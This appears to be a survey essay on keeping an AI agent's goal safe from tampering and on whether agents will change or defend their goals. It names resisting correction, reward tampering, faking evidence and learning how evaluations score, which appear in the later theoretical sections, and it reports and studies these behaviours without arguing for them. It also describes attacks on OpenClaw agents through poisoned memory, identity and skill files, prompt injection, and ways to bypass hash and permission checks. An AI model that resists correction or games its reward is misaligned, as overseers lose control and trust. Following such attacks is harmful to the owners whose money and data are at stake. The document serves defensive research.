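The monitor's log can still help an auditor. If it shows that the agent proposed 40 payments to unlisted suppliers in one day, the agent is probably not following the rule in SOUL.md against such payments. A log with no blocked payments is harder to interpret, because the agent may have followed the rule or may have received no invoices from unlisted suppliers.

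## Keeping others from changing the goal

Any method that lets an owner change a goal may also let somebody else change it. A safeguard therefore has two error rates: how often it allows unauthorised changes, and how often it blocks changes the owner wants. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, a read-only chip prevents strangers from editing the goal but also prevents the owner from updating it, while an unprotected file allows both.

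### Who can write to each form

| Where the goal is | Who can change it | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Developers, and any agent with write access to the repository | Review that the release system enforces, and signed releases |
| System prompt | The vendor's staff, or the operator who deploys the agent | The same review as for code, and a record of every version |
| Goal files | The owner, often the agent, and third parties whose text persuades the agent to edit them | File permissions, signatures and owner approval |
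| Conversation | Users, and third parties whose text the agent reads | Checks by the harness before each action |
| Task handed to a sub-agent | The main agent | A rule that the task may add restrictions but not remove any |
| Weights | Developers, people who supply training data, and anyone who can replace the file | Restricted access, a signed weights file and records of the training data |

Review works only if nobody can skip it. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 did skip it. File permissions have a similar weakness if the agent's own program enforces them. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of the text-processing code may be able to bypass the access controls. A permission set in the operating system avoids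 this if the agent's account cannot change it.

A digital signature suits a file that changes often. The owner uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of SOUL.md, and the harness checks it with a matching public key before loading the file. If anyone alters a single character, the check fails. The secret key has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign its own edits. The signed text also needs a version number, because otherwise somebody could restore an old file whose signature is still valid.

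Signed versions also preserve a history of changes. *MutMem* (2026) points out that after an ordinary update, the stored value does not show who authorised the change or what it replaced. But a signature is no evidence that the content is right. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes signed missions for robots controlled by language models, warns that a valid signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written. If the owner signs a payment limit of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the harness will accept it.

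Signatures can cover derived goals too. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) describes a system that signs every prompt and rejects any derived prompt that relaxes its parent's restrictions. For example, a main agent with a payment limit of 1,000 could give a sub-agent a limit of 500, but not 2,000.

### Why ordinary text can act as a goal

All these methods protect a stored goal, but an attacker may be able to influence a language-model agent without changing the file. By contrast, the grid-world program takes its goal from two numbers in goal.txt, and nothing on the board can change them unless a programmer has written code that allows it. Parameterised queries can give databases a similar separation by keeping the command apart from the user's input, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

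Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the owner or from a stranger's e-mail. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent it completely, and recommends conventional safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

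An injected instruction might override the owner's rule for one conversation. It might also lead the agent to write a new rule into SOUL.md, which would load in every later session.

There is a mathematical argument that models of the usual design cannot offer a guarantee against this. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

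½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.

The representations of trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap somewhat when the text enters the model, because a word starts with the same representation whatever its source. Deeper in the network, where context alters the representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect protection, but not a low error rate. Even a 1% error rate could be serious, since attackers would look for the texts that the model gets wrong. The theorem does not apply if a program outside the model decides which actions to allow, or if the model's architecture keeps trusted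 and untrusted text apart.

### Separating instructions from data

The easiest approach is to state in the prompt which sources have priority, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evidence that this helps little when instructions conflict. Training helps more. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools last. During training, another model searched for lower-priority text that would make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-priority instruction, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had broken it.

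After training, the model kept to the higher-priority instruction in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. When people adapted their attacks to the model, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of those attacks still worked. Training slightly lowered the quality of the model's answers, which won 66% of comparisons with an older model's answers, down from 71%.

Four levels of priority may be too few for an agent that takes instructions from several files, users and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with up to 12 levels. Leading models passed only about 40% of the tasks, although none contained disguised attacks. One mistake failed the whole task, so a model that resolved each conflict correctly 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of tasks with six conflicts.

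Another option is to change the model's architecture. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of tokens that the surrounding program has labelled as data, turning each pair of numbers (x, y) into (−y, x). The word "pay" in an e-mail labelled as data then enters the network in a different form from "pay" in an instruction.

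They fine-tuned small open-weight models with this change on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. The models then scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher on following instructions only when they were presented as instructions. The success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method depends on correct labels. If an agent copies a sentence from an e-mail into SOUL.md, a harness that labels text by file will present it to the model as an instruction.

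A model may also need to know who is asking. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent programs in the OpenClaw family and found that none gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what that person may do. It then tested ten models on pairs of requests that differed only in whether the agent had authority to carry them out. To pass, a model had to carry out the authorised request and not the other.

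Without any information about authority, the two requests in each pair looked identical, and models passed 5.8% of pairs by chance. With verified source labels and a list of permissions, they passed 49%. Adding an outside check that blocked every unauthorised action would have raised this only to 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, which such a check can't prevent.

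### Tampering with a live OpenClaw agent

Agents that edit their own files combine these problems. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a computer with working connections to Gmail and to the payment service Stripe, using accounts they controlled. They divided its stored state into knowledge (MEMORY.md), identity (the files that hold its role, values and owner's profile) and capability (its skills, some of which include executable scripts). They tampered with one kind at a time, then checked whether a later request led to one of 12 harmful actions, such as sending out private records or issuing refunds without review. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation:

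| State tampered with | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Knowledge | 74.4 | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Identity | 64.3 | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Capability | 68.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

Even Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, became more than three times as likely to cause harm after tampering of any kind. Tampering with the identity files worked only if the agent accepted the change and later acted on it. Opus accepted 65.4% of these changes. When the researchers edited the files directly, it took the harmful action in 60.8% of cases.

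Written warnings gave partial protection. On Sonnet 4.5, adding safety principles to AGENTS.md lowered the rate for identity tampering from 85.4% to 49.2%. A security checklist lowered it to 9.2% when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session, but the rate was 76.2% when they installed the checklist and left the agent to decide when to use it. With the checklist loaded, the rate for capability tampering was still 63.8%, because a model can run a script without reading it.

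Wang and colleagues then tested a protection for the knowledge and identity files. They made two matched sets of requests, one asking for unwanted changes and the other for legitimate ones, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. These are the percentages that the agent wrote to its files:

| Requests | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
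| Unwanted, no protection | 92.6 | 89.5 | 97.4 | 68.4 | 87.0 |
| Unwanted, with protection | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Legitimate, no protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Legitimate, with protection | 13.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 | about 6 |

They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn, because attackers exploit the same files the agent uses to adapt, and current models can't reliably distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones.

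The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The protection was an instruction in AGENTS.md to show the user any change that could affect the agent's future behaviour and wait for approval before writing it. Updates still waiting for approval counted as blocked, so an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would have scored 0% on both sets, whether or not it could tell them apart. Gemini and GPT-5.4 came close to 0% on both.

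The test measures how reliably each model obeyed. Sonnet wrote 16.8% of the unwanted changes and 13.2% of the legitimate ones without waiting, and a lock on the files would have stopped it from making both kinds of change.

The downside for the owner depends on what happens after the agent asks, which the test did not cover. Suppose the agent proposes every change it would otherwise have written, and the owner approves 98% of the legitimate proposals and 10% of the unwanted ones. (These two rates are invented.) About 98% of legitimate updates go through. Unwanted changes rise from 5.0% to 13.2%, because the owner approves a tenth of the 82% that the agent now proposes. An owner who has to answer dozens of requests a day may approve more than a tenth, a problem that Pirch and colleagues call approval fatigue.

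### Designs that might escape the trade-off

The owner could lock the files that contain an agent's role and values, such as SOUL.md, and leave its notes open, since the agent does not need write access to SOUL.md to record a contact's details. That would not be enough, because tampering with knowledge caused even more harm in the OpenClaw study than tampering with identity. The agent would also have to stop accepting its notes as justification for risky actions.

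Screening the notes for suspicious content is unlikely to achieve this. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of prompt injections in one test but none of 360 false memories, which looked like ordinary statements. Several recent designs instead track where each note came from. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a note the agent derives from other text gets the lowest authority among its sources, and only the owner can raise it, either directly or by advance approval. Without this rule, an agent could summarise a stranger's web page, and the summary would look like the agent's own memory.

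Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how well such labels work and what they cost. Six models handled simulated office tasks over 60 sessions, in which outside documents contained false payment details and other planted items. In one condition, the model saw a label on each memory giving its source. In another, the harness also enforced the labels, so that an action could not rest on an outside fact until the user had confirmed it. The table shows the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action:

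| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The 5% for Llama came entirely from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, the figure rose to 15%.

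With enforcement and no attacker, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without a defence. Each of the 15 legitimate outside facts required one exchange with the user, after which the harness treated it as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent needs, not on how often it uses them. With labels shown but not enforced, the three most cautious models completed only 70% to 75% of requests unaided. When the harness merged the user's answers with untrusted notes, the answers became untrusted too, and the models repeated their questions.

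This is the best evidence that the trade-off can be much milder than the OpenClaw figures suggest. It is limited because the attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The memories were also mostly facts such as account details, not an agent's role or values. Asking the owner about every change to a role should be less of a burden, since roles change less often than facts.

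Precise tracking can further reduce a defence's effect on ordinary use. In a test with memory shared between several users, *SAFE-Mem* (2026) prevented every planted action while removing 2.0% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved. Two other defences also prevented every planted action but removed about 70% of those memories.

Some apparent gains in safety come from leaving out features. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with SeClaw, a hardened variant, in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, partly because SeClaw lacks some features that attackers exploit. With Opus 4.6, the success rate was about 22% on every platform.

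OpenClaw's approval manager can hold high-risk tool calls until somebody authorises them, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If it also held every write to SOUL.md, the agent could still propose changes but could not make them alone. The approval would have to come through a channel that the agent cannot use, and every other route to the file, such as a shell command, would need the same check. Yang (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, with signed goals and a separate system that controls permissions and can restore earlier versions, but has not built or tested it.

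### Confirming a robot's rules with a server

Vanderelst and Winfield considered running the check for ethical robots on a secure server rather than on the robot, and having the server disable any robot that failed. For example, the robot could send a hash of its rules, which the server would compare with the hash of an approved version. The one-line edit that made their helpful robot aggressive would change the hash, so the server would disable the robot.

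This check would catch someone who can edit the rules but not the program that reports them. A hacker with full control of the robot could send the approved hash while running different rules, or remove the check. Hardware that measures the program before it starts would make that harder, but the designer can leave that hardware out. A strict check would also disable a robot that lost its connection while helping someone.

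Vanderelst and Winfield themselves doubted that the scheme, though feasible, would deter determined designers or hackers. They argued that engineering cannot prevent unethical robots, that preventing them requires regulation and legislation, and that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour.

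## Whether the agent will change or defend its own goal

Locks and signatures limit who can change an agent's goal, but a lock can fail, and an owner may deliberately give the agent write access so that it can improve itself. The designer then needs to know whether the agent will change its own goal and whether it will let its owner change it. In the simplified mathematical agents that theorists have studied, both answers depend on how the agent scores a future in which its goal has changed.

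### Why an agent might keep its goal

The best-known argument is that a capable agent will not change its goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explains why. An agent that can rewrite its own software has good reason to, because a faster algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a rewrite that subtly altered its goal would also affect all its later actions. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, those actions would work against its present goal. An agent that compares futures by its present goal will therefore reject the change.

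Omohundro also expected an agent whose goal was implicit in its algorithm to work out the goal and state it explicitly, so that later versions of the agent could pursue it. Philosophers call goal preservation a convergent instrumental goal, one that helps an agent achieve a very wide range of other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of a paperclip-maximising agent, which would by default try to stop anyone from tampering with its goal.

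Omohundro allows three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

- The goal may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, the best way to maximise it is to rewrite that function.
- The function may take up a lot of storage, so the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
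- A new goal may deter an enemy. An agent could add a term that values retaliation and let others see it.

Deterrence is the most practically important reason for an agent to change its own goal. Suppose thieves know that pursuing them would cost an agent 15 and recover only 10. They can rob it safely unless they can see that it has given itself the goal of punishing thieves at any cost.

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an agent he designed to follow the general rule. The agent is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Its initial code contains axioms, statements the program takes as given, about its hardware, its own code and its utility function. The initial code also contains a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs. When the searcher finds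 a proof that a rewrite is useful, the agent makes that rewrite.

In the grid world, such a machine might find a way to make its search routine twice as fast. If it can prove that the faster search will raise its score, it adopts the change. It could also consider changing b from −1 to 1, but it would first have to prove that an agent that collects rocks will score better under the current value, b = −1, which is false on any ordinary board.

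The proof must also show that continuing to search for a different rewrite would not be better, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. His survey *2006* (2007) notes that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher itself. Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) adds that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. That can hold only for proofs from the machine's own axioms. A rewrite may be useful even if its usefulness can't be proved from those axioms, and the machine will not make it. The proofs also do not protect against a badly chosen utility function, because the machine judges every rewrite by the function its user supplied.

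### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in their 2016 paper on self-modification and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. The agent can make any change at any time, so if it leaves its goal alone, the result also applies to agents with less ability to change their own goals.

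Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant utility of u per step is then worth

u × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = u / (1 − 0.9) = 10u

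Suppose also that honest play earns an average reward of 0.5, and that an agent with the new function, which no longer has any reason to play well, earns 0.1. Counting from the first step after the command, three types of agent reach different conclusions:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score a future step | Policy it expects to be acting at that step | Value of playing on | Value of the command | Choice |
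|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each type. For the hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal, no policy is worth more than always choosing the function that returns 1. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so the highest possible total in this example is 10. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later policy will behave. After switching to that function, the agent might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

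An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, so it predicts the same future whether or not its goal is changed. The theorem for such agents is that changing the goal makes no difference to the value they calculate, which gives them no reason to seek or avoid the change. The danger is that they may damage themselves by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

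Realistic agents behave as Omohundro predicted. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a policy that acts worse in some situation. Its beliefs give every possible observation some probability, so that situation might arise. By the current utility function, the new policy is worse in that situation and never better elsewhere, so its expected value is lower and the agent doesn't adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The theorem covers only situations that can arise from the agent's own choices, so a policy it adopts could still act badly in situations it never reaches.

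A realistic agent can still improve itself. If a better search routine raised its average reward to 0.6, the change would be worth 6, and the agent would make it.

An agent can keep its utility function intact and still tamper with the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so even a realistic version might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a similar robot that counts its victories in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly. He thinks the problem disappears if the goal refers to what should happen in the world, but the example of diamonds seen through a camera shows that such a goal can be very hard to write.

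### Why a realistic agent resists correction

Suppose the chess agent's designers want to replace its utility function so that it teaches beginners, which requires losing many games on purpose. The corrected agent would earn 0.2 per step by the present function, worth 2, compared with 5 if nothing changes. A realistic agent would therefore give up any amount of utility below 3 to prevent the correction, for instance by spending time on blocking the update. It rejects the correction, as it would an arsonist's suggestion, because its present function rates the outcome lower.

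Everitt and colleagues describe one of the remaining problems with realistic agents. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because it typically estimates that trying unfamiliar actions would lower expected utility. A designer who is certain of the goal may accept both effects, but few designers can be certain.

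### Rocks and diamonds with the wrong numbers

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for designs that protect a goal without resisting correction. They use the grid world in which the agent can flip the score's two numbers by stepping on their tiles, and a user tile sets both numbers to their intended values. This time the numbers start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, when the user wants the opposite. The designers hope the agent will go to the user tile and avoid the number tiles.

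To compare the designs, suppose there is one diamond and one rock, the agent can have either or both in the goal area for ten steps, and the time spent walking doesn't matter. The last column uses the numbers the user intended:

| Design | How it scores the future | What it does | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | By whatever numbers are in force at each step | Sets both numbers to +1 and brings in both objects | 0 |
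| Plans around goal changes | By the present numbers, while expecting later numbers to control its later moves | Avoids the user and the number tiles, and brings in the rock | −10 |
| Ignores goal changes | By the present numbers, as if they would control all its later moves | Passes the user, who corrects the numbers, and brings in the diamond | +10 |
| Learns the intended goal | By its estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then brings in the diamond | +10 |
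| Follows a safe policy's goal | By the numbers that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | Brings in the diamond | +10 |

The standard learner receives 20 points by the altered numbers and none by the intended ones. The agent that plans around changes, again the realistic one, predicts that after a correction it would bring in the diamond. By its present numbers, bringing in the diamond loses 10 points and bringing in the rock earns 10, so it walks around the user to avoid the correction.

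The agent that ignores changes does not treat the user as a threat, because it plans as if its current numbers will always control it. It sets off to fetch the rock, passes the user on the way, and switches to the diamond when the numbers change. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so it would have brought in the rock if the direct route had not passed the user. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area before a correction and removing them afterwards.

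Like the ignorant chess agent, this agent is indifferent to changes to its goal, so its owner can correct the goal, but the agent has no reason to protect it from accidents or strangers. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting or correcting the goal matters more. They also cite work suggesting that common learning algorithms may already differ in how they handle goal changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally plan around such changes. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, may naturally ignore them.

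The agent that learns the intended goal treats it as an unknown fact. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. If it brings in one of them without asking, it has an even chance of scoring +10 or −10, for an average of 0. If it visits the user first, it scores +10 either way. It therefore seeks out the correction that the realistic agent avoids. But the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour reveals the intended goal, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from experience. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative. It may also pursue information too eagerly, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

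The last design uses a safe policy that the designers choose in advance, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent has already learned how the user sets the numbers, so it can predict what they would be if it had followed that policy, and it pursues the goal those numbers specify. The agent gains nothing by flipping a tile, because that doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy. However, it may ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the user sees that the first delivered diamond is glass and changes the goal. Under the safe policy the agent would never have delivered it, so the user would not have made the correction, and the agent continues to collect glass.

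Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs so that an agent learns the intended goal while ignoring possible changes to its learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

#### The assumptions

The results for the two agents that judge by their present numbers depend on conditions that a real system may not meet:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate, much like Omohundro's agent that deters thieves.
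- The reward function scores states of the world and not the reward numbers themselves. This rules out goals that refer to themselves.
- For the agent that plans around changes, the reward function also carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

The analysis also assumes a fixed intended task, clearly defined actions and an agent that learns while it operates. It can show that an agent has no reason to tamper with its goal, but not that the goal was good.

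These designs also don't stop an agent from faking the evidence its goal depends on. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four squares, and stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. One remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the board instead of its latest view. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and further training might change how the agent represents them. Information about the scoring rule is useful both for doing a task and for faking it. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how they were scored.

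### Write access makes the evaluation rule decisive

In these models, whether an agent with write access changes its goal depends on how it evaluates the change, not on whether the goal is code or data. Each type of chess agent would make the same choice whether the command replaced a function in the source code or a line in a file. A hedonistic agent with access to its own repository would rewrite a hardcoded goal, while a realistic one would leave an unprotected goal.txt alone.

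The form of the goal still affects how easily the agent can access it. Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop a capable agent, which would treat them as problems to solve. If it could not edit its own code, it might build another agent to make the changes, or run an interpreter and change the program that the interpreter reads. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. A barrier is still useful until the agent can get around it, and an owner can inspect a file permission far more easily than an evaluation rule.

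Nobody wrote a language-model agent's evaluation rule or can read it from the weights, so the only evidence of whether the agent will defend its goal is its behaviour, and that evidence is mixed. Unprotected OpenClaw agents accepted most unwanted changes to their own files, which does not suggest a strong tendency to protect their goals, but some models have acted to preserve learned preferences during training. The same model may accept some changes and resist others, depending on whether it treats a request as a task to carry out or as a threat to a preference.

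### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent with a goal also has a reason to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a necessary means to any goal the agent has.

In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time. The conclusion is only that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable steps towards one's goals. It is not a prediction that agents will do so.

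A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with a variation. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she is choosing something that will prevent her from achieving a goal she still has. The critic considers her irrational at that moment, because keeping the goal is a necessary step towards a blue wall.

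Much of the disagreement disappears in a formal model, where the designer has to specify how the agent scores the future. If Marian scores every future day by her present goal, a blue wall is worth 1 and an unfinished wall 0, so she presses the button. If she counts only failures of goals she has at the time, she finds none either way and has no reason to press it. Southan, Ward and Semler show that the first rule does not follow from instrumental rationality without further argument. But a designer can build an agent with that rule, and training might produce one. In the discussion, one of the authors accepted that AI systems might preserve their goals for this kind of reason.

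Even on the usual view of rationality, the prediction that an agent will defend its goal may be weaker than it sounds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, which still allows for exceptions.

Some exceptions can come from having several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in a discussion of self-preservation, that what helps an agent achieve one goal need not help it achieve its goals as a whole. Arguments that agents will preserve their goals have the same gap. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each diamond it delivers and 10 points for accepting a correction from its owner. If accepting a correction means delivering four fewer diamonds, the agent still gains 10 − 4 = 6 points by accepting, so it accepts. The designer then has to specify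 what counts as a genuine correction, and the agent has a reason to protect the part of its goal that values being corrected.

### Totschnig and Dennis on goals and knowledge

Another objection is that an agent's goal can't stay fixed while its understanding of the world grows. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) disputes what he calls the "finality argument", which he attributes to Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. The argument is that a rational agent never changes its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal, and changing the goal would make it harder to achieve.

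Totschnig first considers the objection that people sometimes change their deepest goals. Defenders of the argument can reply that evolution left people with conflicting drives, whereas a programmer can give a machine one clear goal. He grants that this reply has some force, then turns to what the goal means.

An agent told to maximise the number of paperclips has to decide what counts as a paperclip, such as whether a bent piece of wire still counts after the agent has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. Specifying the alloy and dimensions doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. An agent that found those theories to be confused would have to reinterpret its goal, as people today would if given a goal involving phlogiston, a substance that early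 chemists wrongly believed was released in burning. The agent's actions might then change completely even though the wording of its goal stayed the same.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid by the values it recognised. He concludes that fears of a paperclip maximiser are unfounded, but so are hopes of controlling an AI of human ability or above through its original goal.

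Totschnig's point about meaning matters for goals written in ordinary language. A file containing "don't damage anything valuable" can stay the same, with a valid signature, while a new model interprets "valuable" differently. His point about validity is less convincing. The grid-world planner picks the plan with the highest total, and adding the belief that its score serves no worthwhile value would not change any total. An agent would need a mechanism that lets such a belief change its goal, and Totschnig does not show that every general intelligence must have one.

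Dennis (2020), a computer scientist who has also worked on verified robots, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that AI systems may well change their goals, but for more practical reasons. She argues that the finality argument requires an agent that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, and that no such agent can exist because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. Suppose the realistic chess agent predicts that an update will raise its average reward to 0.6, worth 6, but the update actually damages its goal and lowers the reward to 0.1, worth 1. The agent installs the update and changes its goal by mistake.

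An agent might also change its goal deliberately, because practical agents do not always maximise expected utility. Finding the best action can take too long, so an agent may settle for one that is good enough. Suppose the chess agent accepts any plan worth at least 4 under its current goal. It might then adopt a new goal if doing so was worth 4.5, even though keeping its current goal was worth 5. A risk-averse agent may also reject the action with the highest expected utility.

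Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires an agent to change its final goal, as Totschnig's definition says it does. An agent with the fixed goal of serving humanity could make paperclips until there were enough and then choose something else to make, and most people would probably call it autonomous. She also sees no reason in principle why designers could not supply the values that guide such choices, although nobody yet knows how to specify human values accurately. This leaves more room for control than Totschnig allows, but an owner would have to protect the values as well as the goals the agent derives from them.

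### Agents without a fixed top-level goal

Capable agents may not have one final goal to preserve. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes the usual picture of such agents as a "wrapper". The agent has many general abilities, such as inferring what people think or finding simple explanations, and a fixed goal outside those abilities directs how it uses them. Nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change the goal.

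The essay questions why training would produce this structure. The abilities are what make a system useful, and people have similar abilities without a fixed goal. They revise what they care about and often welcome the change. A similar AI system might be uncertain about its values and open to persuasion, which would make it less dangerous than a determined maximiser.

One reply is that changing goals may be unstable. A grid-world agent whose goal parameter b alternates between 1 and −1 every hundred steps would push a rock into the goal area, pull it out again, and repeat this forever. If it plans beyond the next switch and judges the later steps by the current value of b, it would gain by fixing b at that value. This argument shows how a fixed goal could arise from changing ones, but it assumes a realistic agent. An agent that ignored future changes would have no reason to fix b. The human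 example shows that a general intelligence need not have a wrapper, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

### Keeping the evaluator outside the agent

A designer who wants a stable goal could try to keep the part that judges success out of the agent's reach. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a design, later called GOLEM, in the blog post *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (Goertzel, 2010). He compares the fixed part to a parent who watches a child grow up and keeps reminding it of its original goals.

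The agent has a predictor, which estimates how likely a program is to lead to each possible future, and a separate goal evaluator, which scores those futures. A searcher looks for better programs. A fixed tester checks candidate predictors against a record of the past, and another fixed program uses these parts to choose what the agent will run next. The agent can therefore replace its predictor, its searcher and the program that controls its actions, but not the parts that evaluate them. The goal also includes preserving this arrangement.

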